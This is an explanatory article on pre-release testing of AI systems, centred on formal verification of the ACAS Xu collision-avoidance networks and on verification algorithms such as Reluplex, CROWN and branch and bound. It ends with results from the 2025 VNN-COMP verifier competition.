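# Simulation and formal verification of AI systems before release: what they can and cannot establish

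## What testing before release is asked to show

Testing before release covers everything developers do to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system will behave before people depend on it. Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system follows a rule for every input in a stated set. They can run the system on a sample of the cases they expect and count the failures. They can also run it in a simulation, with simulated traffic, users or tools, and observe the effects of its outputs. Makers of aircraft software, driverless cars and chatbots rely on these methods to very different degrees, mainly because their systems differ in size and some tasks are much easier than others to specify exactly.

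Simulation and formal verification support different kinds of conclusions, which are easy to confuse. A developer may announce that a system "passed verification" or "showed no failures in a million runs", and a reader may take either statement to mean that the system is safe. Whether the reader is right depends on what is inside the system and on the rule that the developer checked.

### A network that advises a turn

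Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system as the last protection when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of these systems, ACAS X, which looks up the best manoeuvre in a table that engineers computed in advance. The table for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, took more than two gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. As an early prototype, researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes.

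Each network described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A strong turn is 3 degrees a second. Which of the 45 networks runs depends on the previous advisory and on how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

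Inside, a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its nodes stand in layers. Each node multiplies every number it receives from the layer before by a fixed factor, the weight, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. The hidden layers, those between input and output, then apply an activation function, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which lets a positive sum through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a one-input example, max(0, 2x + 1): an input of 3 produces 7, and an input of −4 produces 0. For a whole hidden layer the rule is

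V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i the grid of weights and B_i the list of biases. Training is the automatic adjustment of weights and biases until the outputs match a set of examples. Each aircraft network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in all, which works out at about 13,300 weights and biases. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, and reading them would not show an engineer what the network will advise. But the arithmetic is exact and fully known, and that is what makes proof possible at all.

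A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, runs on similar arithmetic with some further operations, but testing it is very different. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. The network returns a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of runs. The input is text of widely varying length instead of five numbers with known ranges, and the same question can get different answers. Size is another difference. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the benchmark networks in a competition for verification tools have between a few hundred and a few million parameters (weights and biases), while recent language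 models can have hundreds of billions.

### Writing the rule down

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do for a stated set of inputs or situations. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a network's specification as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on the input and Ψ is a condition on the output. The network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ. A counterexample is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ.

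Property 5, one of the rules that Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote for the aircraft networks, requires a "strong right" whenever an intruder is close by and coming from the left. Φ specifies that the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left of the nose, and on an almost exactly opposite heading. It also specifies that the aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 400. Ψ requires that "strong right" get the lowest score. The rule applies to one of the 45 networks, the one used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and there is no vertical separation left.

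This box fills about six billionths of the volume spanned by the full ranges of the five inputs, so a tester who drew inputs uniformly at random would land in it about once in 176 million tries. Real encounters are not spread evenly, so this figure does not estimate how often the situation arises. Small as it is, the box contains infinitely many inputs if they are treated as real numbers.

Other specifications need no knowledge of aviation. Local robustness, which Albarghouthi calls the most-studied property, requires that small changes to one input leave the network's answer unchanged. Formally, a network is δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For a photograph, δ might be a barely visible change in each pixel. The idea fits sentences less well, because adding the word "not" is a small edit that ought to change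 the answer.

No one can write a full specification of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. People use learned networks for such tasks, as Albarghouthi observes, because they cannot capture them in mathematics, and only partial properties can be proved. "Give a helpful and harmless answer" is even harder to specify. Even an exact specification may be the wrong one. *Software Testing and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) distinguishes conformity to a specification from validation, the question of whether the software meets its users' real needs, because people make mistakes when they write specifications.

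### Four claims

Someone who reports a good test result may be making any of these claims, here with the aircraft as the example:

1. No input in a stated set breaks the rule. (For every input in the box of property 5, the network advises "strong right".)
2. Failures are rarer than a stated rate. (Fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a near collision.)
3. The testers looked for failures and found none.
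4. The system will be reliable in use. (Operators can fit it to their aircraft and trust it.)

Establishing that no input breaks the rule requires a proof or, if the number of cases is finite, a check of every case. Sampling can only refute the claim, by finding a counterexample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier certification method for ACAS Xu, which ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. They argue that the network can also receive inputs that lie between the tested ones, and that the test does not rule out a wrong advisory for those inputs.

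The program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returned "unknown" for every property would be sound. A complete verifier may take longer than anyone can wait. In practice, engineers often accept a sound but incomplete verifier, which can handle larger networks but raises false alarms.

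A claim about a failure rate depends on how often each situation comes up, which a specification does not include. For aircraft, this information comes from an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft move when they are close together. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that the models behind ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. A tester draws encounters from the model, runs the system and counts the failures, then uses statistics to work out how many runs without a failure are needed to support a given rate. For language models, the equivalent is the misbehaviour rate, the share of conversations or tasks in which a defined failure occurs. A counterexample does not refute a claim about a rate, because the input that causes the failure may almost never occur. But the claim can become false without any change to the system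 if the mix of situations changes, or if an adversary searches for inputs that cause failures and uses them repeatedly.

A report of "no failures found" is only as informative as the search behind it. Finding no failures in ten thousand random encounters is different evidence from finding none in ten thousand that an optimiser steered towards collision. The steered search is much better at finding faults, but its raw failure count does not give a failure rate, because it deliberately selects bad cases. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

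A claim that a system will be reliable in use is a prediction, and no single method can establish it. Records of the system at work are the most direct evidence, but they are available only after release. Before then, the best a developer can offer is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can include proofs, rates and searches, and it must describe the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, users, tasks and circumstances in which people are meant to use the system. The aviation term for these conditions is "operational design domain", and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats them as a key part of the developer's argument. For the aircraft networks, the conditions include a short list of ranges, such as distances up to 60,760 feet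 and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The developer of a general chatbot can state who may use it and for what, but cannot list everything users will type.

### Open loop and closed loop

Property 5 concerns a single run of the network, which takes in five numbers and returns five scores. Engineers call this kind of check open loop. In flight, the aircraft turns in response to the advisory, which changes the distance and the angles, and a second later the network runs again on the new numbers. A closed-loop check covers the network together with the world its outputs change.

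*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) counts a state as unsafe when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no time left before they lose vertical separation. Every input that property 5 covers already meets this definition, because the intruder is at most 400 feet away and vertical separation is already lost. At the highest speeds covered, two aircraft on opposite headings close 400 feet in about half a second, in which a strong turn changes the heading by one and a half degrees. Proving property 5 would therefore establish a fact about the network but almost nothing about whether the aircraft can avoid the near collision. More generally, a network could give defensible advice at every moment and still keep the aircraft on course for the intruder by switching between left and right. Conversely, one bad advisory may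 do no harm if the next one corrects it.

Closing the loop requires a model of the world. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be verified. For the aircraft, Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. They call several of these assumptions fairly strong, but argue that a safe system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A collision under these conditions would therefore count against the networks, but a proof of safety would hold only for intruders that never turn. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables the environment model would need.

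### From the model to the world

A proof about the network applies to a mathematical object that computes with exact real numbers. Getting from that object to a conclusion about an aircraft in traffic takes three more steps, and the proof alone does not justify any of them.

The network has to run on a computer, which rounds numbers. A score that wins narrowly in exact arithmetic may lose after rounding, so the engineer needs a bound on the rounding error, or a proof that the right advisory wins by more than that error. Verifiers also round numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues took measures against accumulated rounding error in their tool but concede that these measures do not guarantee soundness.

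The program then becomes part of a larger system. In flight, its five inputs are estimates from sensors and tracking software. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, altitude reports arrive in rounded steps, bearing is hard to estimate and its errors persist from one moment to the next, and gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder to answer the system's signals. If the intruder is 0.21 radians to the left and the tracker reports 0.19, the network receives an input outside the box of property 5, and the proof no longer applies. An engineer can fix this by setting a limit on the sensor error and proving the property over a box widened by that amount. The limit is a claim about hardware, so it needs measurements to support it.

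The last step is from the system's output to its effect in the world, which also depends on what other people do. TCAS, the rule-based system that ACAS X is to succeed, projects each manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. A proof about the advisory logic could not have covered that, but a simulation could have if its designers had thought to include pilots who obey the controller. This is a question of simulator fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces the aspects of reality that affect the result. Katz, Moss and colleagues regard flight tests as essential for the same reason, even though simulation can cover situations too dangerous or expensive to fly.

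Regulators have built this separation into their procedures. A joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean (2021) describes a W-shaped development process with separate checks of the learning process, the trained model as implemented, and whether the system or subsystem meets its requirements.

Showing that a failure at one step of the chain carries over to the next also takes an argument, though usually one that is easier to make. A counterexample in the mathematical model may not occur in the program, which rounds its numbers, or it may describe a position that no aircraft ever reaches. The engineer can often check by running the program or the simulator on that one case.

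The chain is similar for a language model, but its links are looser. The weights run on serving software that rounds numbers and picks tokens at random. A product adds standing instructions, filters and tools, and users supply the rest of the input. Dolcetti and colleagues complain that few verification methods cover the whole system rather than just the model. They mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, as a source of new points of attack. If a developer adds a tool, the weights stay the same, but the earlier tests were run on a different system from the one people now use.

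## Mathematical proof: how a neural network is verified

A verifier takes a network f, a set D of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs. Its task is to settle whether

for every x in D, f(x) is in P.

Local robustness has this form. D contains every input within δ of a chosen input x*, and P contains every output that gives the label of x* the highest score. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) simplifies the statement by adding a layer to the network that subtracts the score of each other label from the score of the label of x*. The network is then robust at x* if none of these differences is negative anywhere in D. Verification now means finding the smallest value that the network's output takes on D, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes as an optimisation problem. If the smallest value is negative, the input that produces it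 is a counterexample.

The rules for the aircraft networks have the same form. Property 3 of the ten Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. D contains the inputs with a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the nose, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (3.14 would be exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. P contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The network must therefore advise some kind of turn rather than doing nothing.

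In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample. A counterexample to property 3 is an input for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. All four inequalities must hold for the same input, so one search is enough. Property 5 requires "strong right" and fails if any of the other four advisories scores lower, so it takes four searches. For the same reason, verifying robustness for a classifier with ten labels takes nine searches.

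### Two cases for every ReLU

If a network consisted only of weighted sums, its output would be a linear function of its input. Computers can efficiently find the smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, a problem called a linear program. ReLUs make the network nonlinear because each has two states, active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. A ReLU is linear in either state, so a verifier can solve the problem twice, once assuming that a given ReLU is active and once assuming that it is inactive. If neither case contains a counterexample, there is none. But every further ReLU doubles the number of cases, so an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs produces 2^300 linear programs, about 2 × 10^90.

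Most of these combinations cannot occur, because all the sums depend on the same five inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), the number of separate linear pieces in a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n nodes grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). For six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five inputs, this is 50^30, or roughly 10^51, ignoring constant factors. That is far fewer than 2^300 but still far too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore need ways to avoid splitting, or to dismiss many cases at once.

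### How Reluplex searched the cases

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and a permitted range. Some trial values may be out of range, and the procedure repairs them one at a time, adjusting other variables so that all the equations still hold. It stops when every value is in range, or when no adjustment can bring an out-of-range variable back into range, which proves that there is no solution.

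Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the sum that goes in and the value that comes out, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, between 0 and 1, and two hidden nodes. One node receives the input, the other receives its negative, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. The task is to determine whether the network's output can lie between 0.5 and 1. All trial values start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, which forces the first node to produce 0.5 although its incoming sum is still 0. It repairs the mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5, which requires raising the input to 0.5 as well. The second node now has a sum of −0.5 and an output of 0, as the ReLU function requires. Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either ReLU.

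Reluplex split a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrowed the ranges of other variables, and the developers often observed that after splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, no others needed splitting. When the assumptions led to a contradiction, Reluplex traced it to the split responsible and undid all later splits at once.

They compared it with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. Two general-purpose logic solvers answered none of the questions and two others answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The ten safety properties were harder:

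| Property | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours on settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proven, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proven | 7.8 |
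| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proven | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proven | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proven | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
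| 9 | Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proven | 28 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proven | 5.5 |

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and left 5 undecided. All ten properties are open loop, and Bak and Tran later showed that the same networks can fail in closed loop.

Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex also refuted property 2 for 35 networks, but the developers decided that those networks were behaving acceptably. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. These counterexamples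 revealed a fault in the specification.

The size of D has a large effect on the running time, because in a larger box more of the sums can be either positive or negative, which leaves more ReLUs to split. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one of the networks. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. They also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

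### What NP-completeness implies

Complexity theory can show whether a better algorithm could avoid the explosion of cases. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem (that P ≠ NP).

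The question "does this ReLU network have a counterexample?" is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating logical formulas into networks. In the problem known as 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a clause with the parts q1, q2 and q3 becomes

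1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies the whole formula. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in this argument. Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can always be written down with a manageable number of digits, and their method for forcing real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 did not quite work. The repaired proof reaches the same conclusion and extends it to networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

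The theorem means that no one should expect a complete verifier to be fast on every network and every property. NP-completeness alone does not imply that every complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case, even if P ≠ NP, although *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online tutorial, infers this. Froese and colleagues derive a result of this kind from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, going through all the linear pieces is essentially the best any algorithm can do in the worst case. The exponent in their bound multiplies depth by the number of inputs, so having few inputs helps much more in a shallow network. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 300 nodes has on the order of 300^5 pieces, about 2 × 10^12, compared with 10^51 for the aircraft network.

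None of this shows that the networks people actually train are hard to verify. For property 3, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network. But *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not all depend on precisely aligned weights that a little random noise would disrupt. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, even if every weight and bias receives random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005). Random noise does make the hard cases easy for the simplex method, which explains why that method performs well in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

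The proof uses formulas for which either some choice satisfies every clause or every choice violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The gap between the two outputs and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the gap almost always remains larger. An adversary still constructs the starting network, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not cover typical trained networks. Only experience with verifiers can show how hard those networks are to verify.

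### Interval bounds

Many verifiers do not follow individual cases at first. They compute limits on what each node can produce over the whole of D. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this goes. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y ≤ 3, and if possible that y ≤ 2.5.

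Interval arithmetic passes the lowest and highest value of every quantity forward. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are sound but too wide to prove either property. In fact, y cannot reach 4, because h1 reaches 2 only if x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only if x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it replaces h1 and h2 with their ranges, which don't record that both depend on the same inputs.

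This loss can get worse with each layer. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* gives the example of two nodes that always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −2 and 2, and the next layer starts from that overly wide range. But interval arithmetic is fast, because it needs only one pass through the network. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that plain intervals are adequate for two to five layers and useless beyond about twenty.

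### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each node depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU by straight lines that are guaranteed to lie above or below it. If z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the line through the two end points of the graph lies on or above the ReLU everywhere in between:

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

For l = −2 and u = 2 this is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Applied to both nodes of the example, it gives

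y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, which the intervals did not capture, so linear relaxation proves y ≤ 3. A verifier that uses only this method must answer "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, because a bound of 3 does not show whether y ever exceeds 2.5.

For deeper networks, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into an algorithm called CROWN. It works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every h with a line in z, then writes each z in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs are left. If the expression multiplies h by a negative number, an upper bound on the result needs a line below the ReLU instead of one above. The final expression is a linear function on a box, and a simple formula gives its largest value. CROWN also needs l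 and u for every intermediate node, which it gets by bounding the earlier layers first. It also works for smooth activation functions if one can find lines above and below them. Zhang and colleagues report that a network with more than 10,000 nodes took about a minute on one processor core.

The linear lower bound h ≥ αz on the ReLU's output is valid for any α between 0 and 1, but some values of α give a much tighter lower bound on y than others. In the example, setting α = 1 for both nodes gives y ≥ 2x1, which can be as low as −2. Setting α = 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. Later versions of CROWN automatically adjust α for each node, step by step, to improve the bound.

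### The limit for one neuron at a time

Better lines cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 in the example. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both sums are 1, so both ReLUs output 1 and y is 2. The upper line allows each ReLU to output 1.5, which makes y = 3. Proving y ≤ 2.5 requires ruling out this combination, which no method can do if it describes each ReLU separately by a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ReLU outputs 0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2, so a sound convex region must include both of these points and every point on the line between them, such as z = 1, h = 1.5.

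The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph is a triangle. Its top side is the upper line, and its two lower sides are the lines h = 0 and h = z. Wang and colleagues describe verifiers that pass all three sides as constraints to a linear-program solver. This method is slower than CROWN and often tighter, but in the example it still gives 3. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* calls this limit the convex barrier.

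One way past it is to describe several ReLUs together. In the example, |z1| + |z2| equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it never exceeds 2. Each ReLU outputs at most the absolute value of its sum, so y ≤ 2 without any splitting. The drawback, according to the tutorial, is that the number of constraints needed to describe k neurons jointly grows as 2^k. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so no method can be expected to be fast on every network.

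### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to go back to splitting, but to compute bounds for each case and split further only where the bounds are too weak. This is called branch and bound. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a verifier might first split on the sign of z1:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. With the upper line for h2, the bound is y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3. This case needs another split, on the sign of z2.
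  - If z2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
  - If z2 ≥ 0, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The largest of these bounds is 2, and the network reaches it, for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The verifier needed three final cases instead of four because it didn't have to consider the cases for z2 separately when z1 was negative. In a large network, avoiding one such split early can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

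| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | No | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound, split on both signs | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Branch and bound is complete because fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear, which leaves nothing to approximate. Only unstable ReLUs, whose sum can take either sign in D, need to be split. If time runs out, the weakest bound among the remaining cases still holds for all of D.

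Every split also adds a constraint on the inputs, and early versions of bound propagation could not make full use of it. Suppose the verifier is examining the case in which z1 and z2 are both at most 0, and needs an upper bound on x1. The box alone gives x1 ≤ 1. But the two sums add up to 2·x1, so x1 cannot be positive. Linear-program solvers can exploit this, but they are slow. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, does it by adding multiples of the constraints to the bound:

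x1 ≤ x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2.

Because neither z1 nor z2 is positive in this case, the inequality holds for any nonnegative β1 and β2. With both set to 1/2, the right-hand side is x1 − x1 = 0. The verifier can start with any nonnegative multipliers and improve them step by step, and the bound is valid at every step. Graphics processors can do this for many cases in parallel, and Wang and colleagues measured speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with linear-program solvers.

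A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the range of x2 into four equal strips narrows the ranges of the sums within each strip, so the upper lines fit more closely. The bounds for the four strips are 2.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4, which is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. This method works well for five inputs but is infeasible for the thousands of pixels in an image. The verification tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

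The tools in that report combine several of these ideas. α,β-CROWN uses adjustable lines and β multipliers together with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that trim the relaxed region. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, it records the combination and does not try it again.

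### Training networks that are easier to verify

The computation needed for verification depends largely on the number of unstable ReLUs and on how loose the bounds are, so developers can reduce it before verification begins. In certified training, they compute bounds over a small box around each training example and penalise the network when those bounds fail to guarantee the right answer. This pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* also mentions spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, and advises developers to avoid great depth and complicated activation functions.

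The worked example shows why this can reduce accuracy. If the first node computed x1 + x2 + 2, its sum would never be negative in the box, and the verifier would not need to split on it. But the node would contribute only a linear term. A network whose ReLUs are all stable on D is a linear function there, so it cannot represent a boundary that bends within D.

The tutorial reports that training for robustness consistently lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and lowers it more as the box grows. Its evidence on the size of the loss is weak. It puts the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at about 70 per cent, but cites no source and omits the size of the perturbations, without which the figure means little. It also presents the trade-off as a mathematical fact in one passage and as still debated in another. Developers should expect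 to give up some accuracy for provability, but they cannot work out from these general arguments how much they will lose on a particular task.

### Certificates that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier's report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check because it depends on the entire search. Verifiers are also complicated programs that can contain errors. Reluplex works with rounded numbers, so its developers could not guarantee soundness. Szász and colleagues write that the solvers inside some other verifiers may rely on shortcuts that break soundness, and cite earlier work that exploited numerical weaknesses in one of them.

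The competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues set out show the same asymmetry. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the counterexample is genuine, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points instead of earning 10 for a correct answer. But if no tool finds the counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

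A proof certificate would make the claim of safety checkable too. It is a record of the reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check without repeating the search. For y ≤ 2.5, the certificate could consist of the three final cases of the branch-and-bound proof and the bound for each. The checking program would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is correct. It would not need a strategy for choosing splits, and it could calculate with exact fractions. For a larger network, each case would include multipliers, like β1 and β2 above, that combine the constraints into the required bound.

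In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed two directions for future work: producing proofs that can be checked externally, and replaying Reluplex's results in exact arithmetic. One obstacle is the size of such a proof, or certificate, which has to account for every case that remains at the end of the search. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network. Short certificates probably don't exist for every true property. Sälzer and Lange showed that a counterexample is always short, but if every true property also had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, and most complexity theorists doubt that it does. Certificates for particular networks may still be short enough to use. A checked certificate would remove the need to trust the verifier, but it would not establish how the network behaves once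 a computer rounds its numbers.

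## Tool competitions: which networks and properties can be verified

The broadest evidence about which networks can be verified comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their verifiers on a shared set of problems. The figures below are from the sixth edition, of July 2025, reported by Kaulen and colleagues. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the results of the seventh for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

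### Rules and scores

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Two shared file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, ensure that every tool works on the same problem. Each team picks one of three rented computers that cost the same. Two have a graphics processor, and the third has more processor cores. Teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours, so a tool usually has seconds or minutes for each instance.

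A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing improves a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 94 per cent of the time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which means a benchmark of 12 instances counts as much as one of 1,080. On a small benchmark, one wrong answer can cancel all the points from correct ones. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, solved 11 of the 12 instances in a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, got the other one wrong and scored zero.

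The participants vote on the benchmarks. In 2025, the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams supported formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. Seven tools completed the evaluation. The organisers scored them twice, because some counterexamples break a property on one computer but not on another. Strict scoring allows no numerical error when the organisers replay a counterexample, while tolerant scoring allows a margin of one millionth. The table covers the regular track, which had 2,699 instances.

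| Tool | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Instances solved, strict | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
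| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

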